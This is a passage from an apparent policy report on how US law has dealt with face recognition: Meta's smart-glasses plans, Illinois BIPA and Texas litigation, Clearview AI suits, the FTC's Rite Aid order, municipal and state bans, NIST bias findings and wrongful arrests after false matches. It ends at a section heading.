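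By mid-2024 neither Amazon nor Microsoft had announced an end to its pause. Their practice since then is less certain, but Congress had still not passed the national law that Microsoft set as its condition by late 2026. None of the three promises affected Clearview or the specialist suppliers that already served the police, so their effect on policing was small. They also did not push Congress into acting.

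### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

The latest test of restraint involves Meta, which had abandoned the technology. On 2 November 2021, just after changing its name from Facebook, the company announced that it would end face recognition on its platforms and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It has sold Ray-Ban camera glasses since that year, and on 13 February 2026 The New York Times reported that it was planning to add face recognition to them, possibly within the year. An internal memo, quoted in the letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), recommended a launch "during a dynamic political environment" when the groups likely to attack it would be busy with other things.

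Those groups did object. EPIC (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission that Meta might track everyone in the cameras' view, even if wearers could identify only some people. In a coalition letter, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) warned that abusers could use the glasses to find women who had fled them, and that immigration agents, some of whom had already worn the glasses on operations, could use them to pick out targets. On 17 March, Senators Markey, Merkley and Wyden accepted that the feature might help blind people but asked how Meta would get consent from bystanders.

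In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had already shipped much of the software in the phone app that accompanies the glasses. The feature's internal name was NameTag, the same name as the 2014 app. Meta had publicly said it was still "thinking through" face recognition. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) adds that much of the code had been there since January, and that more than 50 million phones had the app. Three AI models detected faces, cropped them and turned them into templates, which the app would compare with a gallery on the phone. The app would also crop and store the faces it failed to recognise.

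The feature was not active, and Meta would not tell WIRED whether it had already created the gallery. If the gallery held only a few hundred people the wearer knew, false matches would be far rarer than in Clearview's searches. The consent objection would remain, because the glasses would have to scan every stranger in view to find acquaintances.

WIRED published on 4 June, and Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. Meta denied that the timing was related. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, had first replied that "the feature does not exist", but now called it "purely exploratory". Ten weeks later, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reported a newly published patent for a system that would recognise people and compile video highlights of an evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, but the patent and the code together suggest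 continuing interest. On 29 October Wyden and Markey wrote to Meta again, this time about the glasses in general. Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) quotes their complaint that Meta may keep the images and use them to train AI. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) gives 25 November as the deadline for a reply.

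In Meta's case, exposure came before release, whereas Clearview had been selling its product for 11 months when Hill's article appeared. Meta, which has a large reputation to protect, removed the code within a day. It did so without a new law, but nothing prevents it from putting the code back.

### Did restraint achieve anything?

Google and Facebook's restraint limited how many people had face search, since Google could have put it on every Android phone. It did not stop a start-up from building a tool anyway, partly out of pictures from the two companies' own sites. In 2026 the police have face search, and so do people who seek out a site like PimEyes, but most people don't use it. Allyn reported in 2023 that most observers of Silicon Valley expected the large companies to give in eventually, as they had with chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later Meta had come close,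 but had not released the feature. The large companies also feared the Illinois law and European regulators, so voluntary restraint was only part of the reason they held back.

A little under eight years passed between Schmidt's statement in May 2011 and Clearview's first police contract. The rival claim is that company restraint gave legislators this time and they wasted it. However, restraint can't explain the whole gap. Before about 2014 the software was too poor to search billions of casual photographs, so a start-up could hardly have built Clearview much earlier, whatever Google did. The complaint about wasted time fits Congress, but the European Union adopted the GDPR in 2016. For 30 months of the gap, the executive branch was waiting for a voluntary code.

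Restraint may also have made legislation less likely. The best tools stayed inside the companies, so the public judged face recognition by failures like the one in Tampa, which helps explain the surprise in January 2020. If Google had released its app in 2011, there would probably have been victims to cite by the time the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, and Schmidt expected governments to respond with laws. No one can know whether those laws would have been good, or whether they would have come before people got used to the app.

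Still, Congress could have started from the Commission's consent rule without waiting for a product. For 16 months, the companies' representatives would not accept even a weaker version of that rule, although by Bedoya's account most of the leading companies were asking for consent anyway.

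## Older United States laws applied to face recognition

The consent rule that trade associations rejected in the Commerce Department's talks was already law in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, took effect on 3 October 2008, five years before the department announced the talks and ten years before Clearview's first police contract. Legislators were reacting to the collapse of a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, and did not have face searches in mind.

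### A law about fingerprints

Pay By Touch ran the largest fingerprint scanning system in Illinois, with pilot sites in grocery shops, petrol stations and school cafeterias. After it went bankrupt in late 2007, its customers' records went up for sale, and according to Insler, in *How to Ride the Litigation Rollercoaster*, thousands of people wondered what would happen to their data. Senator Terry Link introduced a bill in the Illinois General Assembly on 14 February 2008. The bill's findings named the company and justified a separate law for this kind of data on the grounds that people can change a compromised Social Security number but not a fingerprint. The legislature passed the final version unanimously, and it was in force less than eight months after Link introduced it.

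The Illinois law covers retina scans, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry" as well as fingerprints. Link's bill also covered public agencies, except in criminal investigations, but the enacted law covers only private entities, so it has never restricted police forces' own searches.

BIPA requires a company to publish a schedule for destroying biometric data. Before collecting any, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. It may not sell the data at all. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees. This private right of action is the law's only means of enforcement, and no regulator checks whether companies comply.

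### Seven quiet years

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) was little used for years. In December 2015, 86 months after it took effect, a federal court in Illinois hearing a case against the photo-printing company Shutterfly said it was "unaware of any judicial interpretation of the statute".

The quiet years had two causes. Until about June 2011, few companies used faces in ways that ordinary consumers might have sued over. Facebook then introduced its tag suggestions, which required a face template of each user. The relevant law had been adopted 32 months before this release, so the regulatory lag is minus 32 months. But Illinois users didn't sue Facebook until April 2015, nearly four years after the release. They had no easy way of knowing that Facebook had made templates of their faces, and their lawyers had no earlier judgment to rely on.

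Suits against Shutterfly and Google followed. The companies argued that because BIPA excludes photographs, it also excludes templates made from them. Courts refused to dismiss the cases on that ground. Google also argued that an Illinois law could not govern its servers elsewhere, but the judge noted that Illinois residents had taken the photographs in Illinois and uploaded them from there. In January 2016 a federal court in Illinois dismissed one case against Facebook because running a website that Illinois residents could visit did not give the court authority over the company. Facebook still had to defend itself in California, where it has its headquarters.

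The bigger obstacle was a dispute over who could sue. BIPA lets a person "aggrieved" by a violation sue, and the companies said this meant someone who had suffered a real loss. The Internet Association (2018), a trade group for large internet companies, made this argument to the Illinois Supreme Court in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), a case about an amusement park that had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. On 25 January 2019 the court held that a violation alone was enough to sue. It reasoned that waiting for a further injury made no sense when the law's purpose was to prevent a harm that nobody could undo.

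Six days later, in *Patel v FB 9th Cir Motion to Vacate* (2019), the plaintiffs in the Facebook case asked the federal appeals court to dismiss Facebook's appeal because the Illinois court had answered the appeal's main question. Google had won its case in federal court the month before Rosenbach because federal courts require plaintiffs to have a concrete injury. State courts have no such rule, and *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, reports that the plaintiffs refiled there. Google settled for $100 million in 2022.

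### What the suits changed

Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle the claims in Illinois, which has about 4 percent of the American population. A federal judge approved the settlement in February 2021, almost six years after the first suit and 116 months after the start of the period it covered. About 1.6 million people claimed a share and stood to receive at least $345 each. Facebook also agreed to switch face recognition off for users who had not opted in and to delete the templates of Illinois class members who did not consent. Nine months after the approval, it announced that it would delete all users' templates. The settlement was probably not the only reason, since the company also complained of uncertainty about future regulation.

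*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, lists two other large BIPA settlements from 2022, by TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million). The law also changed products that never reached court. Insler mentions reports that, because of BIPA, Nest sold its doorbells in Illinois without face recognition and Google did not let Illinois users match their selfies with faces in works of art. These changes cost the companies little, and they show that once companies took BIPA seriously, it affected their behaviour in advance.

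Most BIPA suits have not involved faces. By early 2019 plaintiffs had sued more than 200 companies, including tanning salons and a locker rental firm. The typical defendant was an employer whose staff clocked in by fingerprint. These employers collected the kind of data that the legislature had worried about in 2008, but their employees knew they were giving it, unlike the people in Facebook's photographs.

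### The objection to the damages

Businesses mainly complain that the damages bear no relation to the harm. Their best example is a February 2023 ruling against the hamburger chain White Castle, in which the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan without consent was a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger several times a shift could in theory claim millions of dollars. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion and, as ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* (2026) recounts, warned of "annihilative liability". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025) adds that small businesses would suffer most, because they often cannot afford to comply with the law or fight a suit.

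In a passage of the Rosenbach opinion quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer group, the court said that "compliance should not be difficult" and that any expense was likely to be insignificant compared with the harm the law prevents. A company can avoid all liability for collecting a fingerprint by giving notice and getting a signed form. The damages also have to be large enough to make a suit worthwhile, because no public body enforces the law.

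The reply justifies a fixed sum per person, but not multiplying that sum by the number of scans. The hundredth scan of the same finger adds almost nothing to the risk, and $5,000 per person is already a strong reason to get a signature. The legislature came to a similar view. An amendment effective on 2 August 2024, less than 18 months after the White Castle ruling, treats repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method as one violation.

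The amendment did not mention suits already under way, and lower courts disagreed with businesses and applied it only to new ones. Canter's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that the appeals court disagreed with the lower courts on 1 April 2026, reasoning that the change concerned only the remedy. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, one plaintiff had claimed $7.5 million for himself, which would be 1,500 scans at $5,000 each. Under the amendment, his claim for those scans is worth $5,000 unless he can prove a larger loss. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois's own appellate courts had not yet ruled on the question and might decide otherwise.

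A limit on damages per person does little to protect a company with millions of customers. Bilyk's *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) reports that a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go forward in June 2026. The appeals court then declined to hear Apple's challenge to the class. Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026) puts the possible damages at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. In August the Seventh Circuit upheld a win for Samsung because its users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Liability may therefore depend largely on whether a company possesses the templates that its software makes and keeps on a customer's phone. Meta's planned gallery for its glasses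 would also have been on the phone.

### Texas

Texas comes closest to a controlled comparison with Illinois. Its biometric law, in force in its present form since 2009, also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing face geometry or fingerprints for a commercial purpose. Consent need not be written, and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, five times the Illinois maximum. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

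No attorney general did so for about 13 years. Ken Paxton sued Meta on 14 February 2022 over the same tagging feature that Illinois users had challenged in 2015. Meta had announced more than three months earlier that it was ending the feature, so the suit cannot have caused that decision. Meta settled on 30 July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. Paxton sued Google in October 2022, and Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion. That settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so only part of the payment was for biometric claims.

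The absence of private suits therefore delayed enforcement in Texas by roughly seven years, but Facebook's owner paid similar amounts per resident in both states, about $51 in Illinois and $46 in Texas. Paxton reached a settlement with Meta 29 months after he acted. The Illinois plaintiffs took nearly six years because they had to establish what their law meant. The Illinois money went to users and their lawyers, while the Texas money went to the state.

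The comparison supports one argument for private suits, that private lawyers will eventually sue under a law that pays, even if a public official has other priorities for a decade. It does not show that damages must be as high as in Illinois. Lawmakers elsewhere showed little interest in testing a middle course. Washington's 2017 law also left enforcement to the attorney general, and bills with a private right of action stalled in Alaska, Montana and New Hampshire.

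### Clearview in American courts

Clearview was easier to sue under BIPA than Facebook had been. It had no relationship with the people in its gallery, so it could not claim that they had agreed to anything. The Rosenbach ruling had also come a month before Clearview got its first paying customer. The ACLU sued in an Illinois state court in May 2020, four months after the company's exposure.

The two sides settled on 11 May 2022, just under 28 months after the exposure and 12 days before Britain's fine. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. It also required an opt-out for Illinois residents and barred sales to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years. Clearview had told a court in 2020 that it would stop serving private companies, and the settlement made that promise binding.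 The company could still sell searches to government agencies in the rest of the country, which was its main business.

People in other states had a harder time. A federal judicial panel sent eleven suits against Clearview to one judge in Illinois, who had to handle a nationwide class of everyone in the company's database and smaller groups from Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. The first settlement talks failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment that Clearview could not afford. The mediator, a retired judge, attested that the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

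The parties then agreed that class members would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if it went public or was sold, or possibly 17 percent of its revenue over a limited period instead. The trial judge put the stake at about $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of the company at $225 million, and approved the deal on 20 March 2025. Illinois residents would get ten shares of the settlement each, residents of the other three states five, and everyone else one. If every American had claimed, a share would have been worth about 7 cents, so an Illinois resident would have received about 72 cents before legal fees. Far fewer people would have claimed, but even a hundred times that amount, $72, is much less than BIPA's $1,000.

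Two class members from outside the four favoured states appealed, represented by Public Citizen. They objected that the deal would not stop Clearview from doing anything and that the company's victims would profit only if it prospered. A bipartisan group of states supported them, and Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states proposed that Clearview at least offer everyone in the country an opt-out.

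On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval, but for a narrower reason. Everyone who had endorsed the deal on behalf of the class belonged to one of the favoured groups, so nobody had negotiated for the people who would get a single share. The judges accepted that the Illinois claims were stronger and that unequal shares might be fair, but they could not tell whether ten to one was the right ratio when the people getting one share had no representative. They also called it a potential "red flag" that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

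The court rejected the other objections. An injunction under BIPA could protect only Illinois residents, who already had one from the ACLU's case, and the rest of the class relied on a speculative claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself. A trial might have bankrupted the company and left the class with nothing. The objectors also complained that victims would become investors, but they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. The court said that what to do about the business as a whole was "the domain of the political branches". The case went back to the trial judge 78 months after the exposure, and class members had not been paid.

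The Vermont Attorney General's Office (2020) sued Clearview AI on 10 March 2020, 52 days after the exposure, under the state's consumer protection law and a new law on data brokers. Later that year a judge rejected Clearview's arguments for dismissal, which included free speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*. Another judge later dismissed the suit because the state had filed it in the wrong county. The Vermont Attorney General's Office refiled in the right one on 25 April 2025, more than five years after it first sued.

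In a decision signed on 12 December 2025, Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court dismissed the second suit, *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc*, because his court had no authority over the company. Clearview had no customers in Vermont. The state pointed to a free trial for a local bank, the company's entry in Vermont's data broker register and a federal client with an office there. Its main argument was that the database held Vermonters' faces, but the constitutional test depends on the company's own dealings with the state, and Clearview had scraped the internet without targeting Vermont. Richardson contrasted this with Meta, which had tens of thousands of teenage users in Vermont and sold advertising aimed at them. A federal court in New Jersey had dismissed a suit against Clearview on similar grounds that June. Illinois courts could hear their cases partly because Clearview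 had sold its service to agencies there.

Vermont sued Clearview within two months, but 69 months later no court had decided whether the company had broken the law. The obstacle was the geographical reach of a state court. Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, told VTDigger that the ruling was "a classic example of technology outpacing the law", but that description doesn't quite fit, because a faster legislature in Vermont would have faced the same problem unless it could find a stronger connection between Clearview and the state. Congress could remove the obstacle for the whole country, because a federal law would not depend on where the company found its customers.

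### Rite Aid and the general consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission has national reach, and its basic statute bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices without mentioning any technology. On 19 December 2023 it used that ban against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that had run live facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The system started in October 2012, the same month the Commission published its staff report recommending consent.

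According to the Commission's complaint, Rite Aid filled its watchlist with tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor stills from security cameras, and did not test the system's accuracy before using it. Staff followed or accused customers after false matches, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. One person's entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops across the country. Errors were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The company did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from doing so.

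The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any software built from them. The Commission needed no new power to do this, but in 2012 it had lacked evidence of injury. Unlike BIPA after the Rosenbach ruling, the federal ban on unfair practices requires a substantial injury to consumers or the likelihood of one, so in practice the Commission waited until people had been harmed. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in July 2020, 41 months before the order, and it closed its last shops in 2025.

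## City and state bans in the United States

None of those older laws limited a police force's own searches. Oregon barred police from combining face recognition with body cameras in 2017, but San Francisco set the first general limit. Its Board of Supervisors, the local legislature, received the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance in January 2019 and passed it by 8 votes to 1 on 14 May. The ordinance bans the police and every other city department from using face recognition.

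San Francisco's vote came three months after Clearview's first police contract and eight months before the public heard of the company. The city adopted the ban 93 months after the Carnegie Mellon demonstration of August 2011, which is the lag to adoption. Sources differ on when the ban took effect. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, reported that it would do so 180 days after a second reading the following week, or about mid-November. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, gives June 2019.

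### Why San Francisco could act quickly

San Francisco's ordinance came to a vote four months after it was introduced, but the debate that led to it began about ten years earlier. In March 2009 an automatic licence plate reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's Lexus as stolen, and six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle her claims and began to re-examine its surveillance equipment.

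A city also has an easier job than a state or national regulator. San Francisco was deciding what its own departments could buy and use, so it didn't need authority over a distant company. Vermont's suit against Clearview failed because the state lacked that authority. San Francisco's ordinance left businesses free to use face recognition and share the results with the police, so they had little reason to fight it.

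The drafters could copy six other Northern California municipalities that had recently tightened their rules on surveillance technology. According to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a study by an association of American defence lawyers, San Francisco's version requires impact reports, written policies, annual reports and the board's approval, and provides a private right of action for violations. The ordinance added the face recognition ban to this scheme. The supporters listed in ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* range from the Transgender Law Center to the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power.

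Opposition within the city was minimal. The police had tested face recognition on booking photographs but said they had stopped in 2017, so no unit stood to lose a tool it relied on. This is the favourable side of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control. The main critic Mehrotra quotes, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted safeguards instead of a ban.

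Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, worried instead that the technology would improve until it became "the perfect form of surveillance". His concern exposed a weakness in the campaign for bans, because many councils justified them by citing the technology's errors, which can become less frequent as it improves.

### The evidence on bias

The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs that guess whether a face is male or female, a task that is not face recognition in the strict sense. *Gender Shades* sorted faces by skin type on a dermatologist-approved scale and found that two standard test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 and 86.2 percent). Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and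 ran it through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

A program can misclassify a woman's sex and still correctly match two pictures of her, so these figures are not false match rates. But they showed that large companies were selling face software that worked badly for some groups, which made it reasonable to ask whether matching software did too.

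NIST published a study of demographic differences in facial recognition accuracy in December 2019, seven months after San Francisco voted for its ban. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 programs on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False positive rates, for wrongly matching pictures of two different people, often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates, for failing to match two pictures of the same person, often differed by factors below 3. With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

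NIST tested identification programs on 1.6 million American mug shots and reported more false positives for African American women. Some programs did not have this problem, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. The finding is therefore a strong argument against buying an untested program, but a weaker argument against facial recognition programs in general.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that only four of 116 programs tested on mug shots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group. But 1 percent is a lenient threshold, because if the rate applies to each comparison, a program at that rate would falsely match one photo to 16,000 people in a gallery of 1.6 million.

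The error rates from 2018 and 2019 are out of date. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier, reports that it led most of NIST's latest identification tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and that its errors on border photographs were over 40 percent lower than those of its 2025 entry. In slides, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains", using one company's programs from 2017 to 2026 as an illustration, but lists the continued use of old programs as a risk. NIST still tracks differences between groups in *FRTE Demographics*, which has a table, last updated on 5 March 2025, of how both kinds of verification error vary by age, sex and race.

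Lower error rates help less than expected because detectives usually ask for a list of the most similar faces without setting a minimum similarity score. In a larger gallery, the strangers on that list look more like the suspect. Better software is more likely to rank the right person first if that person is in the gallery, but the detective still doesn't know whether they are.

### The spread of bans

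Other cities followed San Francisco before the protests of 2020. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned government use on 27 June 2019, Oakland did so on 16 July, and Berkeley followed in October. By the end of February 2020, Brookline, Northampton, Cambridge and Springfield, all in Massachusetts, had adopted bans or moratoriums. Eight cities, including San Francisco, had acted in a little over nine months, seven of them before the exposure of Clearview.

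The murder of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 then made police powers a national issue. Boston's council voted for a ban on 24 June. Austin, Texas, acted the same month with a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. A campaigner there told The Washington Post (2024) that reforms the community had discussed for years "suddenly became possible". Portland, Maine, and Jackson, Mississippi, followed in August, and New Orleans in December. Portland, Oregon, went further than the others on 9 September by also barring private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, effective 1 January 2021.

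Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020. The pace had risen from a little under one ban a month to about one and a half, so the protests sped up an existing movement. Five more municipalities passed bans in 2021. Biometric Update found none in the next two years, but it had missed one in Anchorage, Alaska. *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*, also from Biometric Update, reports that the city voted 10 to 1 for a near-total ban in 2023.

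### Bans and warrant rules

States mostly regulated police searches rather than prohibiting them. The exception was Vermont, which in October 2020 barred police from using face recognition until the legislature approved it, though it later allowed searches of legally seized devices in child sexual exploitation cases. Massachusetts passed a law at the end of 2020 that lets police search with a court order. Maine's law of June 2021 permits a search when police have probable cause to believe that the person in an image committed a serious crime, although The Verge's *Maine passes the strongest state facial recognition ban yet* describes it as a ban.

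That exception covers the most useful kind of police search, identifying someone a camera recorded committing a crime. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, argues for requiring a warrant. He reasons that police would lose little, since a picture of the crime supplies probable cause, while a judge could refuse a request to identify everyone at a protest. He counts 15 states with some limit on police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 were the first to require a warrant by name.

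| Rule | States at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Warrant, probable cause or court order | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious crimes only | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Defendants must learn of the search | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| A match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
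| Testing and accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |

New Jersey's rule comes from *New Jersey v. Arteaga*, a 2023 case in which an appellate panel held that defendants have a constitutional right to know about a facial recognition search that might help their defence.

More recent totals differ because they measure different things. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with bans or milder rules specific to the technology as of December 2025. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 13 July in a Florida case, gives the latest figure for bans on police use alone, "at least twenty jurisdictions", including Vermont. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a figure of 23 states, which refers to laws on companies'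 collection of biometric data.

New limits have become harder to pass. New Hampshire's House voted down a warrant bill on 5 March 2026, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1283 (2026)* (2026).

### Reversals

Virginia was the fastest to reverse its ban. Its 2021 law effectively banned local police from using face recognition by requiring the state legislature's approval. In July 2022, a year after that law took effect, a new one began letting them run searches on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than a warrant requires. That same month, 19 months after New Orleans banned face recognition, its city council allowed police to use it in investigations of violent crime.

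In October 2019 California imposed a three-year ban on police using face recognition with body cameras, and the law expired automatically on 1 January 2023. Phil Ting, the legislator who had co-sponsored the ban, then proposed a bill to allow police use under conditions. The ACLU, his former ally, opposed it.

Tracol attributes these reversals solely to the rise in violent crime and the argument that face recognition would help solve it. Crime explains the timing, but it is poor evidence against the bans because murders rose sharply across the United States in 2020, in cities with and without bans. The retreat was not general, and Tracol lists 16 local bans still in force in 2025.

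### Searches by other means

A ban on using facial recognition software does not stop an officer from asking someone else to use it. The EFF warned cities of this and advised them to prohibit information derived from face recognition as well. Some did, including Somerville, whose ordinance prohibits the use of data or evidence that face recognition produced. Madison, Wisconsin, and Worcester, Massachusetts, still let police use such evidence from another agency if they did not ask for it, though Worcester's text is less explicit about that condition.

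Stricter wording in city bans did not stop police from asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that San Francisco police had outsourced at least five searches, none of them successful, to a regional intelligence centre and the police of nearby Daly City. Austin police had made 13 requests to the suburb of Leander, where an officer ran the pictures through Clearview and emailed back the results. Some of those searches led to arrests, although Austin barred its staff from using information obtained from face recognition, with certain exceptions.

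San Francisco lets people sue over violations of its ban, but that right is of little use to people who never learn that a search took place. Notice rules like New Jersey's therefore matter even where a ban exists.

Private cameras leave a larger gap. Shops, casinos and non-profit groups can run live facial recognition and pass the alerts to the police, as San Francisco's ordinance expressly allowed. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private network of more than 200 cameras that used face recognition. The city's 2022 ordinance had allowed searches for suspects in particular violent crimes, and live scanning of everyone on the street went well beyond that. The police superintendent paused the alerts a month before the story appeared.

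In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill casino's facial recognition system matched him to someone else. Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project joined his case in September 2026. By October, according to Burt, the city's liability depended largely on how it had trained its officers. A ban on police use of facial recognition might not have prevented the arrest, because the casino ran the search.

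### Wrongful arrests

San Francisco's supervisors voted in May 2019, before the public knew of either of two arrests that followed false matches. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, jailed Nijeer Parks for ten days after a false match in February 2019, but his case became public only in December 2020. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifting suspect, and held him for about 30 hours. In June 2020 his became the first such case to reach the national press.

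The Florida complaint gives the months of both the arrest and the first public report for 12 arrests. The median gap is between nine and ten months, and the longest is 58 months, for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident whom police arrested in June 2021 at the request of Maryland officers. In Liu's terms this is observational lag, and it is long because police seldom disclose that a facial recognition search led them to a suspect.

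In June 2026, the ACLU counted 15 known cases in ten states. This is certainly an undercount. Kentucky is not among those states, but a man there is now suing and says police jailed him on a false match in 2024.

More than half of the 15 cases involved the same mistake with a photo line-up. The software matches an innocent person because he looks like the culprit. Police then put his picture among photographs of people chosen to look like him, not the culprit. A witness comparing the pictures with a memory of the culprit will naturally pick the closest, which is the person the software matched. The detective treats that choice as independent confirmation, though it repeats the software's error. A rule that a match cannot be the "sole basis" for an arrest does not prevent this, because the line-up counts as a second piece of evidence.

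Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit addressed the mistake. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), police may not hold a line-up based on a match alone, and a match and a line-up together are never enough to justify an arrest warrant. Two supervisors must approve each warrant request. Line-ups must use a different photograph from the one the software returned, and witnesses must see one picture at a time.

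Officers must also record how many other photographs of the same person were in the gallery but did not come up in the search. Those missing photographs are a warning sign that the match is wrong, as with the classifier for absent suspects. The department had to audit its cases back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. The city paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement came 53 months after his arrest.

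Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that they had already written a face recognition policy with three independent sign-offs after the Williams case. Detroit officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after another false match and another line-up, so sign-offs alone did not catch the problem.

The same errors continued elsewhere. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) lists two wrongful arrest suits that the ACLU filed in 2026, one in Maryland in April and one in Florida in June. Police arrested the Florida plaintiff, Robert Dillon, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. In *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the ACLU alleges that the investigator did not tell the court that an employee had called the culprit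 a "regular", or that a search of licence plate records had not placed any car of Dillon's nearby. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule that face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads", but according to the complaint, the rule did not specify what evidence an officer needed before seeking a warrant.

Angela Lipps spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a facial recognition match. US marshals had arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She is claiming $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

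The courts may settle that point before most legislatures do. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested over a bad cheque after a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it may not help people like Dillon, whose arrest also rested on a line-up.

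### The police case against bans

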